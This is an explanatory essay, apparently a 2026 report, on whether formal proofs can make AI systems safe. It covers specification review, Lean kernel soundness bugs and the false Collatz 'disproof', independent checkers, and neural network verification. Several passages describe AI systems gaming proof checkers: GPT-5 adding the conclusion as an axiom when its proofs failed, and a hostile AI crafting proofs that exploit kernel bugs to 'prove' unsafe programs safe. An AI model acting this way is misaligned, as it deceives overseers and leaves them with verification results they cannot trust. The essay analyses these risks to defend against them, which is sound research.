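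A device that solves the halting problem could test the inputs one by one, and it would eventually find one on which the program runs forever, if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends. The device can't determine whether the search will end, because it solves the halting problem only for ordinary programs, and the search uses the device itself. Bastounis and colleagues therefore prove that no algorithm can decide every case when k is at least 9, even with such a device. Using definitions with more alternations of "for every" and "there is", they get problems that remain unsolvable with any fixed number of stronger devices.

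The theorem rules out a translator that handles every text of this kind, always gives an answer and is never wrong, but it allows one that sometimes gives no answer. It also has little bearing on a person reading one short statement, who has to settle only one case and may be able to prove that n exists. If not, they can ask the author or add "suppose that such an n exists" to the formal statement, where everyone can see the assumption.

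The difficulty in this example also lies in the mathematics more than the language, since a reader can understand the textbook's definition without knowing whether n exists. So the theorem doesn't show that people's intentions are impossible to capture in a specification, and most software specifications don't depend on unsolved equations. The example is still useful to reviewers, who can check for formal definitions that supply a default value where the original has none.

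Practical failures are a stronger reason for caution. Bastounis and colleagues describe how Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Other AI systems had checked the translations, but experienced Lean users soon found serious errors. For one book, Meta's paper reported that the AI had formalised 56% of the chosen statements, but a reviewer could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Tolmach and Klaus cite a less extreme result, in which 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful.

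### How much people have to read

A specification can be much shorter than the program or the proof, which is the best reply to all these worries. Fermat's Last Theorem and the main theorem about lean-zip each fit on one line, however long their proofs are.

Longer specifications are likely to contain more mistakes after review because reviewers miss some. Suppose a draft specification has one mistake for every 200 lines, and reviewers catch nine out of ten. A 20-line specification then has about a 1% chance of still containing a mistake after review, while a 5,600-line specification would still contain nearly three on average.

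A short statement can rely on long definitions, as in the classification of finite simple groups. Some programs have no short description. A payroll system with thousands of pay rates is mostly a list of people's decisions, and a full specification has to contain the same list. If somebody copies the specification from the program, the proof is worthless. *Implementations as Formal Specifications*, a university course note, explains that a program used as its own specification is correct by definition, however badly it does its job. Accidental features of the program also become requirements. A long specification is still a useful check if people other than the programmers write it from the original rules, since the two groups are unlikely to make all the same mistakes.

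Specifications also change. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* notes that many changes to ordinary software, perhaps most, affect its formal specification, for example by altering the form of an output. Someone may therefore have to review the specification again after each new feature.

A specification may also be short because it covers very little. "The browser never crashes" is easy to read, but a browser that meets it could still send passwords to the wrong website. Other requirements cannot be described formally at all. Philipp had the agents build a messaging program with windows and video, and no proof could show that it ran smoothly or looked acceptable.

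The reply is therefore strongest for components with a simple job that rarely changes, such as compression, encryption and access control. These are also the parts where a mistake can do the most damage. It is weakest for large applications and for broad requirements such as "do no harm", where people may not agree on what the specification should protect.

Researchers could measure how well people review specifications by taking correct specifications of different lengths and planting mistakes of each kind: a missing condition, an impossible assumption, a wrong rule, an omitted topic. Some reviewers would only read the specifications, while others would also see examples and answer questions like TiCoder's. Neither group should know how many mistakes there are. The results would show how quickly reviewers' accuracy falls as specifications get longer, and whether the examples and questions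 offset that decline.

Researchers should also track serious failures in verified software in real use, and record whether the program violated or met its specification. If reviewers caught nearly every planted mistake in specifications of a few hundred lines, and few real failures came from programs that met their specifications, that would strongly support building critical components this way. If reviewers missed many mistakes even in short specifications, making proofs easier to produce would mostly give people more confidence than they should have.

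## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

Even a correct specification gives no protection if the checker accepts a faulty proof. The worst checker errors let someone prove False, a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so that person can also "prove" that any program meets its safety specification. Researchers found several errors of this kind in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, most of them with the help of AI.

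### Why a capable author makes these errors matter more

Proof assistants have always had occasional errors, but these did little harm while people wrote the proofs, because a mathematician's mistake is very unlikely to be one that the kernel fails to catch.

An AI that is rewarded when the kernel accepts its proof can earn the reward by finding either a valid proof or an input that the kernel wrongly accepts. Suppose someone asks it to prove that a program never crashes, but the program does crash on a rare input. No valid proof exists, so the AI will either fail or exploit a bug in the kernel. Even when the statement is true, such a bug may be easier to find than a proof. AIs that are better at finding proofs are also better at finding these bugs, so the kernel has to be more reliable as AIs improve.

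So far this danger is mostly theoretical. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. The only apparent exceptions were publicity stunts in which somebody made the agent look sneaky. But Kim and colleagues saw GPT-5 add the conclusion as an axiom when its proofs failed, so models do sometimes take available shortcuts.

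### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody has found an exception. Starting from 6, for example, the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Gopinathan, who had found the faults around lean-zip, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

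The error occurred when the kernel rewrote certain complicated data type definitions into a simpler form before checking them. In some cases the rewriting dropped part of the definition, so the kernel never checked that part. People who write Lean in the normal way could not trigger the error, because an earlier stage of the software catches the faulty part, but an author can bypass that stage by sending definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura calls the error a programming mistake and says that Lean's logic was sound.

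The disproof also passed nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda checked the part that the kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof happened to trigger both. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner attributes the timing to AI models having recently become good enough to find such bugs.

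The fix was written in an impressive one hour, but that doesn't measure the danger. The disproof attracted experts immediately because it concerned a famous conjecture, and they still needed three days to isolate the error. A false proof that an obscure program is secure might go unexamined for years.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more errors in the kernel. He found several, all of which nanoda caught, and Lean's developers fixed them. By 24 August de Moura had published a second postmortem, on this search. Breitner describes a short spike of bugs that year in Lean's kernel, in other checkers for Lean and in other proof assistants.

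In September the security company Trail of Bits announced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on a fault outside the kernel. Lean lets users save time by running compiled code and trusting the answer. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a text-handling function whose compiled code gave a different answer from its logical definition in an extreme case. That contradiction is enough to prove False. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, and for this one the list would have included an extra axiom that records the trust in compiled code. Comparator, which allows only approved axioms, is designed to reject such a proof.

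### Rechecking in isolation

Some people suggested removing the Lean features that let authors send definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could still write Lean's files by hand or alter its memory. The kernel has to reject every bad definition itself, in a process the proof's author can't reach.

Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, which is another reason to isolate it. The mathematician at Xena put Anthropic's 13 million lines in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete every file on the machine. In October Lean gained a command that exports a finished proof and rechecks it in a sandbox, using the official kernel without the software that normally surrounds it. A stricter mode also runs four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops if its memory is corrupted, whereas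 the ordinary version might return a wrong answer.

### A kernel with a consistency proof

One of these four kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof of False. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

Breitner began on 30 July with a different idea, a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system. Each proof it accepted would have had its own guarantee. After a few weeks the checker could handle much of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. A verified checker avoids this bookkeeping because a single proof about the checker covers every proof it accepts.

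The proof interprets Lean in set theory. Each Lean statement corresponds to a set, each proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set, and False corresponds to the empty set. According to de Moura, the theorem is that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted this way. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Most mathematicians would accept this one. Thomas Hales, in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), points to a 1997 paper that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra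 axioms for some very large infinite sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) makes the connection more exact by showing that Lean and set theory with infinitely many of these large sets (inaccessible cardinals) prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Claims that a program never violates its specification can be written in this form, so for those claims Lean relies on no stronger assumptions than this set theory does.

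The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, which looks circular because an undiscovered error in that kernel might have led it to accept a faulty consistency proof. Other checkers make this less likely. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers and tests, includes the con-leche project as a test case. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* records that a kernel written from scratch in Rust accepts the project in less than three minutes.

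The consistency proof doesn't cover Lean's compiler and runtime. To guard against errors there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has its own compiler and runtime, and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The proof doesn't cover the processor either. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that worked because processors behaved differently from the models used in proofs. Those attacks leaked secrets, which matters little for a proof checker, but a faulty processor could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance. Running the check again on a different kind of machine is an easy precaution.

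The guarantee does not make checking slower. On all of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads. At that rate, roughly 25,000 lines a second, it would check a billion lines in about 11 hours. Speed is therefore not the main obstacle to checking very large proofs. De Moura says that external kernels can't yet handle projects of tens of millions of lines, partly because they have to recheck everything after each change and need a more compact file format.

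Breitner reports that when Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the community used con-leche to check it.

### How much a second checker adds

In June 2026 Lean FRO argued for independent kernels on the grounds that their disagreements expose bugs neither would catch alone. How much protection they give depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Let p be the chance that one checker accepts a given false proof, and let q be the chance that a second checker accepts it too, given that the first has:

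P(both accept) = p × q

Suppose each of two checkers accepts one false proof in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, the chance q that the second accepts a false proof the first has accepted is also one in 1,000, so both accept only one false proof in a million.

Now suppose one in ten of the false proofs that fool the first checker exploits a mistake that both checkers share. Then q is about one in ten, and both checkers accept about one false proof in 10,000. The pair is ten times safer than one checker alone, but would be a thousand times safer if the checkers were independent. Adding more checkers with the same mistake would hardly help.

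Checkers can share mistakes for several reasons. lean4lean, another of the four extra kernels, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because its developer had copied that part of the design. All the checkers implement the same logic, so an error in the logic would affect all of them. con-ron deliberately follows con-leche's algorithm, so it protects against compiler bugs but not against a mistake in the algorithm.

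The Arena now has 36 checkers, and AI has made it easier to write more. Lean's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one written entirely by Claude Code, in a new programming language. The checker failed three tests and gave no verdict on 44 others. Writing checkers in different languages helps protect against compiler bugs, but if the same AI writes several of them, it may get the same rule wrong each time. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

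These figures also assume that false proofs arrive at random, which isn't true of an AI that searches for weaknesses. Even if it guessed blindly, with a one-in-a-million chance of fooling both checkers on each attempt, a million independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A capable AI would do better by reading the checkers' source code and designing a proof that exploits their bugs.

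Against such an AI, it is better to estimate the chance that each checker has any bug the AI could find and use. If that chance is 20% for each checker and the bugs are unrelated, the chance that two checkers both fail is 4%, and the chance that five all fail is about 0.03%. The real figures would be lower, because the AI has to exploit all the bugs in one proof, and some won't combine. But if there is also a 2% chance that all five share a usable bug, the chance that they all fail can't fall below 2%, however many similar checkers people add.

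In July, one proof exploited both bugs even though they were unrelated. Independence made a joint failure harder but didn't prevent it. The failure was possible only with an old copy of nanoda, and Lean's developers now follow changes to nanoda daily to keep their checking services up to date. A verified kernel lowers the chance of a usable bug in one checker far below 20%. It also helps protect against mistakes in the shared logic, which a dozen unverified kernels might all accept.

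### Paulson's objection to large kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks Lean's designers put too much in the kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published a few days after the Collatz disproof, he contrasts Lean and Rocq with systems based on simpler logics, which construct complicated data types and recursive functions from a few basic rules. The construction is tedious, but a mistake in it can't lead to a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean's kernel accepts complicated data types directly, and its July bug was in the code that handles them.

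Paulson also sees no need to store proofs. In the older design that he prefers, a theorem is a protected kind of object. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that any program can combine the kernel's rules of inference, but it can only create a theorem by using them. Once the kernel has produced the theorem, the system can discard the proof. Lean instead produces a full record of the proof for the kernel and other checkers to examine. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first one breaks down, and he notes that in July the independent check failed too. He had never heard of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

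Two days later, De Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further errors found with OpenAI's AI, which is better evidence for having a second checker. This doesn't quite refute Paulson, because researchers found those errors by looking for them, and no false theorem was in circulation for nanoda to expose. But running nanoda would have exposed any attempt to exploit one of these errors.

Stored proofs are also more useful when the author is a stranger. Necula's protocol requires something the sender can transmit and the recipient can check. In the design Paulson prefers, the recipient usually has to rerun the author's program to recreate the theorem, which is risky if the author is a hostile AI. With a stored proof, the recipient only has to read data. A gatekeeper should probably use stored proofs despite their size.

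Paulson's argument for a small kernel is stronger, and Lean's developers seem to be acting on a similar view. In August Breitner released a tool that constructs all of Lean's data types from five basic ones and proves that they behave correctly. Another developer is simplifying the rules of the official kernel. Paulson recommends that people whose main concern is soundness use HOL Light or HOL4, which have very small kernels, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. But AI developers have concentrated on Lean, and moving a proof of millions of lines to another system would be a large project.

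### Checker errors compared with wrong specifications

At present, a misleading proof is more likely to result from a wrong specification than from a bug in the proof checker. Philipp found serious defects in software whose proofs were all valid, and the Lean code for about one in eight of OpenAI's formalised results didn't state the paper's main theorem. The known false proofs that exploited Lean's checkers in 2026 came from people looking for bugs or demonstrating them.

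Checker errors are also easier to deal with than specification errors. Everybody relies on the same few kernels, so repairing one protects all its users, and mathematicians agree closely enough on what a checker should do that they can prove it correct. Each new program, however, needs its own specification, and only people can judge whether that specification is right. Adding more checkers doesn't help with this, because every sound kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

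However, a checker error can do more damage than a specification error. A specification that doesn't mention passwords lets an AI leak them, but it still blocks whatever else it forbids. If the checker accepts a proof of False, an AI can prove that its output meets any specification. Someone who fears that an AI is hostile therefore has good reason to run several up-to-date kernels, including a verified one, even though the specification deserves most of the reviewers' time.

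When someone finds a bug in a kernel, people can recheck all their stored proofs with the repaired version to see which ones fail. This works well for a compression library or a theorem. It helps less when the checker is used to approve an AI's plans, because a plan may already have been carried out by the time the bug is found.

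## Whether the neural network itself can be verified

Unlike a gatekeeper's check of each plan, a proof about the neural network itself would be finished before anyone uses the network. Researchers can produce such proofs for some image classifiers and small controllers, but not for anything like a modern language model.

### The statement to prove

A neural network computes a function f. It takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list f(x), such as a score for each possible label. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the property to prove as:

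∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x))

Here X is a set of inputs and ψ is a condition on the output. In the most widely studied case, X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and ψ requires the correct label to get the highest score. A verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ fails. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

### Bounds on a network with two inputs

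X usually contains far too many inputs to try one by one, so verifiers calculate bounds that hold for all of them together. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU, a very common building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose the output y must never exceed 2.5.

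The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 4, which doesn't settle the question. In fact y never gets near 4, because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1. The bound is loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently.

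A method called CROWN keeps the connection by using straight lines as bounds. When a number a lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(a) is never more than (a + 2)/2. Therefore:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This is better because x₂ cancels out, but 3 is still too high. To get an exact answer, the verifier can consider separately whether each ReLU receives a positive number:

- if both do, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2;
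- if only h₁'s does, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2;
- if only h₂'s does, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2;
- if neither does, y = 0.

So y never exceeds 2, and the property holds.

Intervals get looser with every layer. Suppose a network takes two numbers between −1 and 1 and has ten layers without ReLUs. Each layer replaces the pair with their sum and difference. Two such layers double both numbers, so after ten layers the true values lie between −32 and 32. The intervals, however, double at every layer, reaching −1,024 to 1,024. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw the same effect in networks that read handwritten digits, when they replaced some of CROWN's bounds with plain intervals. The final bounds moved by less than a millionth in the shallowest network, by up to 6 in a deeper one and by up to 792 in the deepest.

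Splitting into cases removes the looseness, but n ReLUs can give 2ⁿ cases, which is four for the example, about a thousand for ten ReLUs and about 10⁹⁰ for 300. Verifiers avoid most of these cases. If the bounds show that a ReLU always receives a positive number, or never does, it needs no split. A verifier can also drop a case as soon as its bounds prove the property there. Verifiers that keep splitting until they have an answer or run out of time are called complete. Incomplete ones rely on bounds alone and may return "unknown", but if they are sound they never report that a property holds when it doesn't.

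### What the hardness result implies

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A network can encode any 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "p or not q or r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(q − p − r) is 1 when the values break this condition and 0 otherwise. The values therefore solve the problem exactly when the terms for all the conditions add up to 0. The network's inputs could also be fractions between 0 and 1, but a second output can detect these because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. A verifier that can always tell whether both outputs can be 0 at once can therefore solve every 3-SAT problem.

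Unless P equals NP, then, no algorithm can settle every question about every ReLU network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. This limit concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. It also doesn't apply to verifiers that may answer "unknown". The annual competition for these tools even includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers solved all 100, in less than two minutes each.

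NP-completeness also doesn't imply that verification takes exponential time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin wrote in June 2026 that a complete verifier must use a search that is exponential in the worst case. Proving that no faster method exists would require a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis. P versus NP is still open, so the result by Katz and colleagues stands, but any stronger claim about network verification that assumed the hypothesis is now unsupported and needs checking.

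The refutation doesn't make verifiers fast, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far too slow to use. Translating a network into 3-SAT also requires encoding all its arithmetic, which takes many more variables than the network has ReLUs.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known success involves ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its advice came from lookup tables of about 2 gigabytes. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), neural networks could do the same job in 3 megabytes, but someone had to show that they were safe.

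The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, while earlier verification tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. The networks' five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and their outputs rank five possible advisories. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their method first ignores the ReLUs and solves the remaining linear equations. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the bounds derived while doing this often show whether a ReLU's input must be above or below zero, so the method has to consider both cases separately for far fewer ReLUs.

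Some of the original proofs took days. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers answered all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The property holds in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the verifiers found flight conditions in which the network violates it.

ACAS Xu suits verification unusually well. It has only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input space into small boxes. Cutting each input into ten slices gives 100,000 boxes, whereas cutting each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image in half gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. ACAS Xu's inputs are also physical quantities, so engineers can state what the network must do in terms of distances and angles.

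### The largest networks so far

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025. It grew to eleven teams and 30 sets in 2026. The table shows some of the 2026 results. A problem counts as solved if the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample.

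| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advisory is acceptable throughout a range of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to some or all of the pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Two other image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
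| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives very small changes to the pixels | 123 of 200 (see below) |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The class is the same throughout a region around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |

Verifiers solved fewer of the transformer problems than of the VGG-16 problems, even though the transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, so size alone evidently doesn't determine how well a verifier does. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are more complicated than ReLUs and harder to bound with straight lines. The choice of problems matters too, because some VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, while the transformer set leaves out every image that a simple method could already verify.

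One verifier, ACT, reported that the property holds in all 200 transformer problems. This is doubtful, because no other verifier reported this for more than 123 and ACT did poorly on the CIFAR-100 classifiers. The transformer set contains almost no known counterexamples, so a wrong report of "holds" would probably go unnoticed.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it to have tight bounds as well as correct labels, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network labels 83.5% of the images correctly, and for 66.0% a verifier can prove that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2 steps on a 255-step scale. For another network, with changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. These proofs don't cover other ways an attacker can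 alter an image, such as rotating it.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

Over two months, two researchers had Claude write almost all of Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in 2026. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 main problems, while the winner solved 3,164. AI can therefore help with this kind of verification too. But Vibecheck is a very good version of existing methods, and it doesn't show that AI can extend them to much larger networks.

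Vibecheck had no wrong answers, but other verifiers did. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier reports that a property holds, there is usually nothing to check. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof in these cases, which a small program could check, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics.

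Hatfield-Dodds also points out that computers don't calculate with real numbers. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Many verifiers reason as if the arithmetic were exact, so a proof may not apply to the network that actually runs. For small networks, Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in thinking this makes the conclusions irrelevant, because a verifier can include rounding errors in its bounds. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the organisers admit that when an output is extremely close to the limit, the verdict can depend on the software that runs the network.

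### Language models

The sentence classifiers in the table are the closest the competition comes to language. One of them detects whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the small classifier takes as input. Researchers rephrase a sentence in various ways and draw the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The classifier failed in 662 of the 1,080 cases.

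A successful proof here still doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, and some rephrasings that nobody thought of may lie outside it. "A small change" has a fairly clear meaning for pixels but is harder to define for text, because adding one "not" can reverse what a sentence means.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It tries to certify that the model's next token (roughly, its next word) stays the same when the numbers representing the input change by up to 0.002. With a small safety margin, this succeeded for 54% of the 50 samples, but tests showed that some certificates were wrong. The researchers increased the margin until the tests found no more errors, which lowered the success rate to 40%. Because they chose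 the margin by testing, the remaining certificates are evidence that the next token stays the same, but they don't prove it. Replacing a word would probably change the input numbers by much more than 0.002.

Current models are thousands of times larger than GPT-2. Verifying them is difficult partly because it takes so much memory, and more hardware can help with that. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split one verification problem between two graphics processors, which cut the memory each needed from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. However, splitting the work this way made the bounds much looser in deep networks. Another way of splitting it left the bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by only 34–39%.

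A weaker guarantee may be easier to get. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to put a reliable upper limit on how often a model produces unsafe outputs, without ruling them out. Such a limit could be useful for ordinary users, whose requests follow a known pattern, but is less useful against an attacker, who can search for a rare request that works and send it repeatedly.

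### Shorter proofs through understanding

The methods above treat a network as arithmetic, without using any understanding of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an understanding can shorten proofs about a network's performance, using small transformers trained to pick out the largest number in a list.

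Suppose the list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values. A brute-force proof of the network's accuracy requires running it on all 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million. If researchers discover that the network first attends mostly to the largest number and then copies that number to the output, they can check the two stages separately. Checking the first stage involves comparing numbers in pairs, and there are only 64² = 4,096 pairs. This proof still has to account for the attention that goes to the other numbers, but it can be far shorter.

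*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn their explanation of a network into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is weak but still true. The method therefore also tests explanations, and Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on accuracy.

The main obstacle was noise, because a trained network follows the two-stage method only approximately, with many small errors that have no apparent pattern. If 100 parts of a network each have an error of up to 0.01, random errors will mostly cancel and leave a total of around 0.1 or less. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign and add up to 1. In a large network with many layers, allowing for the worst case could make the bound useless. Gross and colleagues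 suggest that researchers might have to settle for guarantees about typical errors.

*Evaluating Explanations* lists two later papers that use the method, Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025). The original networks had one layer and did a single, perfectly specified task. Nobody has a comparable explanation of a whole large language model, so nobody can yet build such a proof for one.

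### No formula for honesty

Even a much better verifier would need a property to prove. For honesty, the input set X might be every possible conversation, but nobody knows how to write the property ψ. Whether "the bridge is open" is true depends on the bridge, which is not in the model's inputs or weights. Whether the model is lying depends on what it believes, and nobody can define that as a function of the weights. Harmlessness depends on what people do with an answer, since the same instructions for mixing a pesticide might help a farmer or a poisoner.

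*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that if people could define correctness precisely, they probably wouldn't need a neural network. This is persuasive for tasks such as recognising a cat, since an exact rule for which images show a cat would already be a cat detector. It is less persuasive for partial requirements such as the ACAS Xu properties, which rule out certain dangerous advisories without specifying the best one. Honesty is difficult to verify because people can't yet write even a useful partial specification of it.

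One way around this is to use a second network to judge the first one's output. The competition includes an example in which one network generates an image of a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The best verifiers proved this in 8 of 21 cases and refuted it in 12. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but not that the image shows a car at that distance. Similarly, a proof that a judge network rates every answer as honest would be only as reliable as the judge, and it would have to cover all the strange inputs on which the judge is wrong.

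Another idea is to find features inside the model that correspond to concepts such as deception, and to state the property to be verified in terms of those features. Researchers usually read such features from a simpler stand-in network trained to imitate part of the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026) show in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that these readings are fragile. In one case, the stand-in's strongest features indicated that a request was about cultivating a pathogen. After the request was reworded without changing its meaning, the strongest features indicated workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

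Ladner and Althoff also prove limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the model it imitates, but only one layer at a time, because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model. Special training reduced the proven limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. This is partly due to the model itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time.

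Omohundro grants that proofs about large transformers are unlikely to be practical, so he prefers a gatekeeper. The AI then has to prove ψ(y) only for the output y it submits for release, however large the network is.

But ψ hasn't changed, so this doesn't help with honesty or harmlessness. A gatekeeper also needs a backup for when a refusal is dangerous, such as when an aircraft is seconds from a collision. For a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, engineers can avoid some of these emergencies by finding the bad advisories before takeoff.

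## Whether the physical world can be modelled well enough

A proof about one of the ACAS Xu networks covers only the advice the network gives. Whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on the wind, the sensors and how fast each aircraft can turn. To prove anything about that outcome, engineers need a world model that includes these factors. Sceptics doubt that anyone can build such a model for the dangers that matter most.

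### Symbols, bodies and brains

Dickson's objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. The proof about the Perseverance rover's landing software would still have been valid if a short circuit had stopped the computer and crashed the rover. On Dickson's figures, even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk of a Mars mission. He makes the same point about self-driving cars. Engineers use formal methods to check the car's internal model of the road, but that model is a rough approximation. He expects guarantees about such approximations at best, and only over short periods.

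He also thinks the gravest threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly what a new virus would do to someone, he argues, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading group simulated a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody shows it out of context, and the builder of a chatbot can't know whose minds to model.

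Even a perfect model needs data on the initial state of the system it describes. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes.

These figures are a strong argument against exact prediction. Ammann replies that a safety proof doesn't need it.

### Proving a car can stop

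According to Ammann, the proof needs a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. If every behaviour the model allows is safe, then every real behaviour is safe too. For example, a model that puts a machine's temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is vague, but if it is true, it is enough to prove that a part that melts at 80 degrees will not melt.

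Take a car that has to stop for a stationary obstacle. Let v be its speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and μ the friction between tyres and road. With g = 9.8 m/s², the stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

Suppose the engineers can't give exact values but are confident of these ranges:

- speed: 13 to 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h);
- delay: 0.2 to 0.5 seconds;
- friction: 0.6 to 0.8.

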